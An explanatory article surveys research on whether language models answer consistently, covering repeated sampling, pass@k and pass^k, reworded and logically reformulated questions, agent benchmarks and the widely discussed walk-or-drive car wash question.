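Routing can cause the same confusion within an afternoon. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, software sent each question to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. If someone asked the ferry question twice and it went to a different model each time, the two replies wouldn't show whether either model was consistent. Researchers avoid the problem by requesting a specific version through the developer interface, but chatbot users usually can't see everything that happens between their question and the reply.

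### Memory, and what sessions share

Memory features like ChatGPT's let a new session use information from earlier ones. Anthropic and Google added similar features to Claude and Gemini in 2025. These features add text to the context without changing the model's parameters. If the stored text includes the traveller's Saturday plans, a second reply may be better than the first. But memory can also make answers less consistent, because two people who type the same question may have different notes attached to it.

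Without memory, two sessions share only the model's parameters (also called its weights). Within one conversation, a reply that tells the traveller "you will miss the last boat" stays in the context and makes the model less likely to write "you have half an hour to spare" next. A new session doesn't contain that reply, so it can't affect the answer. A harbour clerk might remember in the afternoon what they told a customer that morning, or the customer might hold them to it, but a model without memory has no such check between sessions. When two sessions agree, it is because the same parameters made the same answer likely both times.

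### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it appears in some sessions but not others under the same conditions, and systematic if it appears every time. A model that draws "catch" in 27 per cent of sessions makes a random error. If it applied the weekday timetable in every session, the error would be systematic, and asking again wouldn't reveal it.

Asking several times and taking the majority answer helps only with random errors. If a model answers correctly in 73 per cent of sessions, the majority answer from three sessions is right 82 per cent of the time, but if it answers correctly in 27 per cent, the majority is right only 18 per cent of the time.

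Researchers use two measures to separate what a model can do from what it does dependably. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. The second, pass^k, is the share that it solves in all *k*. A task with one success in three attempts therefore counts towards pass@3 but not pass^3. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

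pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 73 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (pass@k, with *k* = 3) and a 39 per cent chance of solving it all three times. Across a set of tasks, the difference between these two measures is the share that the model solved on some attempts but not others. The model never solved the tasks outside pass@k, either because it made a systematic error or because its successes were too rare to show up in *k* attempts.

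Researchers who have made eight attempts can also estimate pass^k for smaller values of *k*. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, takes every possible set of *k* attempts from the eight and calculates the share of sets in which all *k* succeeded. A task with six successes scores 15/28, or 54 per cent, for two attempts, 21 per cent for four and zero for eight. The estimate predicts new attempts only if they are independent and the set-up stays the same, so a model update can invalidate it.

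A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only when a lucky guess is unlikely to be correct. Someone who answered the ferry question by tossing a coin would have an 87.5 per cent chance of being right at least once in three attempts. Pass@k is better evidence when the task is to write several hundred lines of code, because guessing would almost never produce a working program.

### Repeated trials of agents

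An agent's task can take dozens of steps, which gives chance more opportunities to affect the result. In the test by Kirmayr and colleagues, a simulated driver makes requests of an assistant that has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules. Fifty of the 240 tasks are ambiguous, and the assistant has to look up the missing information or ask the driver. GPT-5 solved 68 per cent of these at least once in three attempts, but only 36 per cent all three times. In other tasks, it sometimes checked the weather before opening the sunroof, as the rules required, and sometimes didn't. Kirmayr and colleagues infer that models can follow such rules but don't do so consistently.

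Some of the variation comes from the test itself, because the driver is also a language model. The researchers inspected GPT-5's failures over five attempts and found that the driver's mistakes alone had lowered pass^5 by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the type of task.

A later competition used 30 hidden tasks of the same kind. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an entry that paired Claude Opus 4.8 with software to catch rule violations before they affected the driver. The checks raised pass@3 by 13.3 points but pass^3 by only 3.3, because they corrected mistakes in each draft but the model still wrote a different draft every time.

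Newer models show similar gaps on professional work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models complete each of 45 audit workpapers eight times. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had seven models attempt each of 100 programming tasks five times. The tasks were selected to be hard for current models, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code.

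| Source | Tasks | Model | Attempts | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirmayr and colleagues | Ambiguous requests in a car | GPT-5 | 3 | 68% | 36% |
| *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* | Hidden in-car tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 with checks | 3 | 80% | 53% |
| Huang and colleagues | Audit workpapers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 87% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues | Audit workpapers | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 76% | 13% |
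| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Programming | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47% | 9% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Programming | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36% | 15% |
| Peng and colleagues | Industrial projects that should stop early | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% | 32% |

Rows with different numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable, since extra attempts can only raise the first percentage and lower the second.

The audit results contain both kinds of error. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of the 45 workpapers eight times and passed 69 per cent of the attempts. If every workpaper had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 5 per cent of them all eight times, and nearly all of them at least once. In fact it passed 20 every time, 19 sometimes and 6 never. Those six account for 48 of its 111 failed attempts, and the other 63 were on workpapers that it sometimes passed.

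The model that can solve more tasks isn't always the more consistent one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more of the programming tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved more of them every time. On the audits, Claude Opus 5.5 led on both measures, so neither model was more consistent on both kinds of task.

Findings differ on whether stronger models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found low consistency throughout. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Their scoring formula may partly explain the smaller models' results. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Four successes in five score 0.36, while five failures score a perfect 1, so a weak model can look consistent by failing every time.

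*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) avoids this problem by counting separately the cases that a model solved in some attempts but not all. Models had three attempts at diagnosing the root cause of each fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher for the stronger model, Sol, than for the weaker one, Luna. But the share with mixed results was 7 to 8 per cent for Sol, against 32 to 36 per cent for Luna, so the stronger model mostly solved more reliably the cases that the weaker one solved occasionally. The study also compared agents that could investigate a case with a method that had to answer in one go. That method failed all three attempts on 26 per cent of cases, against 14 to 16 per cent for the agents, so some systematic errors may come from how a model has to work rather than from what it can understand.

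In the industrial projects, many errors were systematic. On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, eight of the 13 models that Peng and colleagues tested failed every task on every attempt. Of the 31 tasks that required an early stop, GPT-6 Astra solved ten on every attempt and never solved the other 21. In one early-stop task, a factory's inspectors disagreed so often about which circuit boards to reject that their records couldn't be trusted. All 13 models calculated the level of agreement correctly on their first attempt but went on to analyse the records anyway.

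The automatic scoring counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the report warns against relying on it. GPT-6 Astra's report included such a warning. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models used a more lenient standard, counting an error only if the report relied on the invalid evidence. They estimated that this happened at 47 per cent of the failed checks the models reached.

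## How often do models contradict themselves?

Published rates of self-contradiction range from about 1% of questions to well over half. Much of the spread comes from differences in the models' size and age. The rest depends on whether researchers repeated a question, reworded it or changed its logical form, and on what they counted as a contradiction.

### The same question again

Pinhanez and colleagues gave 26 models the same questions repeatedly and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times in ten. This rule is fairly lenient, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of choosing its most likely option each time would still pass on about 74 per cent of questions.

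Even so, small models were often inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was consistent on 79 per cent of questions at a temperature of 0.3, 62 per cent at 0.7 and 50 per cent at 1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was consistent on 98, 96 and 94 per cent at the same temperatures. Two other models of roughly that size were consistent on 99 and 96 per cent at the lowest temperature. But three models on one test are weak evidence about size, and Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to have been trained on the questions.

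The larger models were also consistent in their mistakes. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 consistently chose the right option on 80 per cent of questions and a wrong one on 18 per cent. Its answers varied on only 2 per cent, so nearly all its errors were systematic. BioMistral-7B, a small model trained on medical text, was consistently wrong on 49 per cent of questions from a medical licensing exam and consistently right on 25 per cent.

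Consistent mistakes have also caused confusion about a study covered in the press. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9 per cent of the hypotheses, compared with 66.3 per cent for GPT-3.5.

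Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, reported the newer figure, rounded to 73 per cent, as the share of statements that received identical answers. But that figure includes only the hypotheses GPT-5 mini judged correctly all ten times. The model was wrong all ten times on another 13.9 per cent, so it gave the same answer throughout on 86.8 per cent and contradicted itself on 13.2 per cent. GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself on 19.8 per cent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, avoids this confusion by reporting separately how often every attempt is right and how often every attempt reaches the same verdict, right or wrong.

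Washington State University's *AI gets a D* quotes Cicek as saying that several hypotheses received five "true" and five "false" answers. But some inconsistency is hard to avoid in this task. Even a marketing professor would have to guess whether an experiment found that a certain kind of advertising increases spending, because the result can't be worked out from the statement alone. A model might sensibly give "true" a probability of 60 per cent, and ten random draws would then almost certainly include both answers. The ferry question is different because its answer is in the timetable.

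The accuracy figures are also less informative than they look. GPT-5 mini was right 80 per cent of the time overall, but it recognised only 16.4 per cent of the hypotheses that the data had not supported. These figures imply that at least about 76 per cent of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that without ever contradicting itself. A test of guessing research results cannot establish Cicek and colleagues' conclusion that such models lack a mental model of cause and effect.

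### The same question in other words

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini reword each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times. They gave all the versions to 34 models and took each model's most likely answer, so that chance played no part. Depending on the test, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15 and 30 per cent of questions on average. Accuracy usually fell as well. On MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the rewordings than on the originals, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

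Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among smaller models, accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51). This may be because the weakest models each chose the same option number every time, whatever the question. The six weakest had almost identical scores on every test, averaging 24 per cent, as one would expect if they answered this way.

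Multiple-choice tests can also hide inconsistency, because a model can only change its answer to one of the other options. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) let 13 models answer in their own words, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems; and MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. The researchers again removed randomness from the models' choice of words.

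Average accuracy typically moved by between 0 and 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But the average can stay steady while many individual results change. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9 per cent on TruthfulQA in the original wording, and the same when the researchers took its most common result across the different wordings of each question. Yet its grade changed on 23 per cent of the questions. It no longer got about a third of its originally correct questions right, but it got right an equal number that it had originally got wrong or declined to answer.

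Faghih and colleagues use two measures to describe this. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model answers wording *j* of question *i* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Then, over N questions,

any-wording accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ c(i, j)

every-wording accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j)

The maximum is 1 if the model gets at least one wording right, and the minimum is 1 only if it gets all of them right. These measures resemble pass@k and pass^k, except that the attempts differ in wording and not by chance. The results for factual questions include these:

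| Model | Questions | Original wording right | At least one wording right | Every wording right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered about half the questions correctly in at least one wording but only a quarter in every wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the higher figure as an estimate of what the model knows, because it's hard to guess an obscure name or date. That is reasonable for SimpleQA but less convincing for TruthfulQA, where some questions have only a few plausible answers. As with repeated attempts, the gap also depends on how many wordings the researchers try.

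If a model has knowledge that its answers don't show, a better prompt might bring it out. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering, and six of seven then gave more correct answers. But several also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9 to 12 per cent and its wrong answers from 40 to 68 per cent, because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1 improved slightly, from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent correct, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

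The paper reports that up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers, a figure that comes from small Qwen models. Answers counted as conflicting if they received different grades, which for factual questions were correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore counted as agreement. Qwen-3 1.7B reached 47 per cent on SimpleQA, but it got only 2.4 per cent of the questions right in any wording, so nearly all its conflicts were between giving a wrong answer and declining to give one, which is inconsistent but hardly a contradiction. For GPT-4.1, the share of sets with conflicting grades was 30 per cent on SimpleQA, 21 on TruthfulQA, 15 on GSM8K and 8 on MATH-500.

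Some of the mathematical conflicts may be the fault of the paraphrases. When people checked a sample from GSM8K, they agreed with the automatic checks about 92 per cent of the time. Each question had more than eight paraphrases on average, so if the other 8 per cent were faulty and scattered at random, about half of the GSM8K sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second model, GPT-5, also checking the meaning. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's usual grade differed from its original one fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent. For Llama-3 8B it fell only from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent. Faulty paraphrases may thus explain a good part of the stronger model's apparent inconsistency in arithmetic, but little of the weaker one's. The paper also prints two different every-wording scores for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0 and 87.2 per cent, so its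 factual results, where people agreed with the checks on 97 to 98 per cent of pairs, are safer to rely on.

The kind of rewording matters too. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) changed yes-or-no questions by swapping in synonyms, swapping in antonyms, adding phrases that invite agreement, or making those phrases stronger. Many models said "yes" more often when the question invited agreement, much as GPT-5 mini tended to accept hypotheses. The models were especially likely to answer inconsistently when the question used an antonym. An antonym changes the question's meaning, so the model has to work out that the answer should reverse.

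### Questions linked by logic

Gu and Chen (2026) tested this kind of inference directly in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Their test, CRTBench, has 350 families of questions. Each family contains a base question and four reformulations whose answers follow from the logic of the original.

In one family, the base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The answer is yes. In one reformulation, the question is whether the ground is *not* wet, so the answer becomes no. Another uses a double negation, "is it not the case that the ground is not wet?", which makes the answer yes again. A third swaps the two halves of the if-then rule and negates both to give its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The last is a control that changes only the grammar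 of the question, from "is wet" to "is made wet". Models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode off answered 98.9 per cent of the base questions correctly, but got all five questions right in only 60.3 per cent of families. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered 98.6 per cent of the base questions correctly and got all five right in 96.9 per cent of families.

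Gu and Chen call the second score "family consistency", but the answers must also be correct. A model would fail if its five answers were perfectly consistent but all wrong. Because the base question belongs to the family, no model's family score can exceed its base score, so some gap between the two is almost inevitable.

A better comparison is with a model that makes occasional, unrelated slips. If GPT-5.4-mini slipped on every question at the rate it did on base questions, 0.989⁵, or about 95 per cent, of its families would survive intact. The same calculation for the other models gives the third column here:

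| Model | Base questions right | Families expected intact | Families actually intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 95% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 82% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 95% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 69% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 78% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93% | 96.9% |

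Only the two GPT-5.4 models without reasoning fell below the expected figure. Random slips can't explain their gap, so the reformulated questions must have been harder for them than the originals. The other models did better than expected because each model's errors tended to cluster in certain families of questions. A model that finds one family difficult may get several questions in that family wrong and still do well on the rest.

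GPT-5.4-mini's score of 60.3 per cent also understates its accuracy on individual questions, because one wrong answer out of five fails the whole family. Its results on each type of reformulation imply that it answered nearly nine in ten of the reformulated questions correctly. Its errors were concentrated in contrapositives and double negations. It got both the base question and the reformulation right in 72.4 per cent of cases for contrapositives and 84.6 per cent for double negations, compared with 98.7 per cent for the grammatical control.

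Gu and Chen infer that particular logical operations cause the failures. The items don't fully support this, because they come from templates and some have the wrong label. For the base question "Is it true that cats are mammals?", the version labelled as a contrapositive asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be making an incorrect claim. The question is clear and the expected answer is right, but it isn't a contrapositive, because the original contains no if-then statement. The low score for contrapositives therefore covers several kinds of question.

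The negated questions have a different problem, which is that they can be ambiguous. In English, "Is it not the case that cats are mammals?" can be a forceful way of asking whether cats are mammals, and people differ in what they mean by "yes" after a negative question. Gu and Chen cite research showing that people also have trouble with negation, and they say the effect is much larger in language models. But they didn't give their questions to people, so we don't know how many families a careful human reader would get entirely right.

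Reasoning greatly improved some results and worsened others. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's family score by 25 points, whereas telling the model to think step by step with its reasoning mode off added only 1.4. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 86.6 per cent with and without reasoning, because gains in some categories cancelled a large loss in another. With reasoning, its share of intact families rose from 50 to 94 per cent on nested negations but fell from 92 to 20 per cent on questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

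The whole loss came from one type of error. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Without reasoning, it gave that answer only five times. When Gu and Chen excluded the quantifier questions, GPT-5.4's family score was 97.7 per cent with reasoning and 85.7 per cent without.

Gu and Chen regard these answers as overcautious. Another possible explanation is that some of the questions are ambiguous. In everyday English, "all the ferries are late" implies that there are some ferries. In standard modern logic it doesn't, so "some ferry is late" does not follow. If the quantifier questions rely on inferences like this, a careful model might have had reason to answer "cannot be determined", but it should then have given that answer throughout a family. The 119 answers fell in 40 families,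 so at least 21 of those families must have mixed "cannot be determined" with definite answers. GPT-5.4 was therefore inconsistent on these questions even if the answer key is flawed.

Weaker models are also less consistent across logically related questions than across paraphrases. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to simulate people's opinions, asking separately how confident each person was that a claim was true and that it was false. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that a claim is true should be 30 per cent confident that it is false. For every model, departures from this rule were larger than the changes caused by paraphrasing. However, when the prompt included evidence about the claim, about three-quarters of Qwen's and Llama's pairs of answers added up to exactly 100 per cent. Explicit negation made Qwen and Llama less consistent but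 Gemma more consistent, which suggests that trouble with the word "not" is only part of the explanation.

### Newer and reasoning models

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. There seem to be no published CRTBench results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both current in late 2026, and no study of reworded questions on the scale of Faghih and colleagues'. The closest evidence on rewording comes from Rabanser and colleagues' work on agents, in which the newest models improved modestly.

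Repeated attempts at the same question are better documented. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives two percentages for each model, which appear to be the share of questions it got right at least once and the share it got right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both reached 100 per cent on the first measure. On the second, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent at very high effort and 74.3 per cent at low effort, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 and 65.5 per cent. If this reading of the percentages is right, the best models of late 2026 still sometimes fail on questions they can answer.

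Models seem to be becoming more consistent, judging by the same figures. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, was right every time on only 49.7 per cent of questions at its highest setting, although it too got every question right at least once. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 per cent at very high effort, about nine points below GPT-6.2 Astra. At low effort the older model scored higher, 80.9 per cent against 74.3, but the margins of error overlap.

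Models released at about the same time can differ a great deal in how consistently they answer. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted how a described person would answer two survey questions, ten times each at a low temperature. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions. GPT-5.4-mini, the model that did worst on CRTBench, scored 0.60 and 0.77.

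In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents decided whether simulated financial returns were predictable, and each agent ran three times on the same data. When the data contained no real pattern, all three runs reached the same conclusion in 80 per cent of cases for the agent using Opus, 85 per cent for Sol and 70 per cent for Terra. When there was a weak pattern, the figures were 85, 70 and 70 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, an older open model, they were 45 per cent with no pattern and 15 per cent with a weak one. Three coin tosses would agree 25 per cent of the time. With only 20 datasets in each condition, the differences between the three stronger models may be due to chance, but the gap between them and Qwen3-32B is probably real.

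The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from models that can work with or without it, since everything else stays the same. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 both ways. At every size, reasoning reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model's usual grade differed from its original one. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 13.7 to 9.5 per cent, and every-wording accuracy rose from 44.1 to 69.8 per cent. Reasoning also reduced variation on the two sets of mathematical problems.

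On SimpleQA, however, reasoning made four of the six models less consistent. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of changed grades rose from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent. A model can solve an arithmetic problem by working through the steps, so different wordings should lead it to the same result. But it can't work out an obscure date it never learned, and reasoning may only give it more chances to change its guess.

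How a model is trained may also matter more than its size. *Measuring LLMs Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (2026) compared models' answers to reworded opinion questions, again correcting for chance agreement. DeepSeek Reasoner, a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were more sensitive to wording. A 70-billion-parameter model would be among the steadier ones in the repetition tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, so a model that gives the same answer when a question is repeated may not do so when the question is reworded.

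## What did the car wash question show?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have meant arriving without the car. The post drew hundreds of comments, and researchers tested the question and its variants over the following months. It is harder than the ferry question in one respect, because the model has to supply the fact that the car must be at the car wash to be washed, whereas the ferry timetable was in the traveller's message.

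### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The best-known test came within days from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Wunderlich describes it in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which also recommends Opper's own products as a partial remedy. Each model received the question without a system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. When each model was asked once, 11 of the 53 chose "drive".

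Opper then asked every model the same question in ten separate calls. Five models were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Two others were right eight times, and GPT-5 was right seven times. Another 12 were right between one and six times, and 33 were never right.

The share of right answers hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. It was 21 per cent on the single call, and the later scores add up to 106 right answers in 530 calls, or 20 per cent. Fewer models passed because they now had to be right ten times instead of once. A model with a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly would get all ten calls wrong, and so count as "never right", about one time in nine.

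Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was one of the 11 that chose "drive" on the single call. Someone who saw only that verdict would have counted it as a success, but Sonar's argument had nothing to do with getting the car to the car wash. Citing studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency, it argued that walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres because producing food to replace the calories burned takes energy. According to Wunderlich, Sonar wrote the same 200-word essay in each of the next ten calls but concluded "walk", which contradicted both the essay's reasoning and the first reply.

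Other models mentioned the car and still got the answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the user might need to drive through an automatic wash, then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

People make the mistake too. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure. Seven models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well. But each person answered only once, so perhaps most people would always get it right and the rest would always get it wrong, whereas GPT-5's score comes from a single model whose answer changed from call to call. The people also didn't have to give reasons, and some may have chosen without reading carefully.

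### Changing the distance

Repeated calls show how often a model fails, but not how much the distance and the goal each affect its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Model Says Walk*, using seven models with publicly available parameters. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

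A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7. The researchers read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so chance did not affect the scores.

They asked about a car wash and a coffee shop, each at the same 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A sensible model should prefer walking to a nearby coffee shop and driving to a distant one, but it should prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. If the goal alone determined the model's choice, the car wash scores would form a flat line below zero.

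None of the seven models produced a flat line. Their preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to the coffee shop, but it was lower by a roughly constant amount, δ:

s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee shop, distance) + δ

Five of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift (δ) | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
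|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The goal of washing the car made "drive" more likely in all seven models, but distance also affected their answers. Qwen3-4B had the largest shift, yet it still strongly preferred walking to a nearby car wash because it so strongly favoured walking short distances. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, had a much smaller shift but preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. It barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its preference to driving. If a test had recorded only right and wrong answers, GPT-OSS-120B would have appeared to notice that the car had to be there, although the goal affected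 its answers less than it affected Qwen3-4B's.

The measurement has two weaknesses. Part of the shift may come from mentioning a car, which the coffee shop questions didn't do. A sloping line also isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who suspected that the car was already at the car wash would be more willing to walk if it was close. But at 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question, which a slight doubt about where the car is can't justify.

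### With and without written reasoning

GPT-OSS-120B's success is surprising because it chose "drive" in only one of Opper's ten calls. The answer format may explain the difference. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, but Li and colleagues measured its preference before it had written anything. In Opper's test it had to give its reasoning, and writing about how short 50 metres is could have led it to choose "walk".

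Other results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. When models wrote answers to everyday questions in which some object must be at the destination, GPT-OSS-120B was right in 32 per cent of trials on one set and 48 per cent on another. But Qwen3.5-27B showed the opposite pattern, so writing before answering may help one model and harm another. It preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the car wash question when it had to answer at once, but was right in 78 per cent of trials on the first set of everyday questions when it could write.

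These comparisons changed the questions as well as the format, so they don't settle whether the format explains the different answers. The comparison for Qwen3-14B is closer. It preferred "walk" in all six phrasings when it had to answer immediately, but Wang reports in *The Car Wash Problem* that it answered "drive" in 15 of 20 trials of nearly the same question when it could reason first. That result comes from a forum post credited jointly to Wang and the model itself, so it needs confirmation. The format is a plausible explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's answers, but testing it would require asking the identical question in both formats.

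### Changing the instructions

Jo tested whether different instructions could correct the mistake. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never chose "drive" in Opper's ten calls, and the car wash was now 100 metres away. Each set of instructions had 20 trials:

| Instructions | "Drive" in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with details about the user and the car | 6 |
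| Adviser, with the STAR method | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the details | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a method for answering job interview questions. It made the model state the task before recommending anything, but gave it no new facts. In all 17 successful replies, the stated task was mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in all three failures it was about the person. Once the model has written that the car needs to get there, it is likely to conclude "drive".

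Wunderlich wrote that the correct answer "isn't accessible to" the 33 models that never gave it. This was wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least. But Jo also reads too much into small differences, crediting the further background with the last five percentage points, which amount to one reply out of 20.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) then tested the same method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a real product, a job interview coaching system called InterviewMate. With the short STAR instructions alone, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials. With InterviewMate's own prompt, which contained the same STAR steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions, it answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

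According to Jo, instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model give its conclusion before reasoning. One reply from a separate test fits this explanation well. It began "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

The main trials fit the explanation less well. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, so the model wasn't simply reaching the right conclusion too late. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it, but only two of those recommended driving. Four other replies recommended driving without mentioning it. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and either instruction could have affected the result.

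The same instructions can also have opposite effects on different models. In Wang's trials, adding the adviser role and STAR reduced Qwen3-14B's score from 15 to 4 out of 20. Qwen3-14B scored 16 with the adviser role and details about the user and the car, a combination that had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a little.

### Why models said "walk"

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have understood that the car has to be there to be washed, even though it got the question wrong. After it had answered "walk" without any instructions, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. The question is a strong hint, but a model that knew nothing about car washes could hardly have used it.

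In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in only 54.8 per cent of cases. The researchers selected and revised the requests to make models fail, so this figure doesn't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

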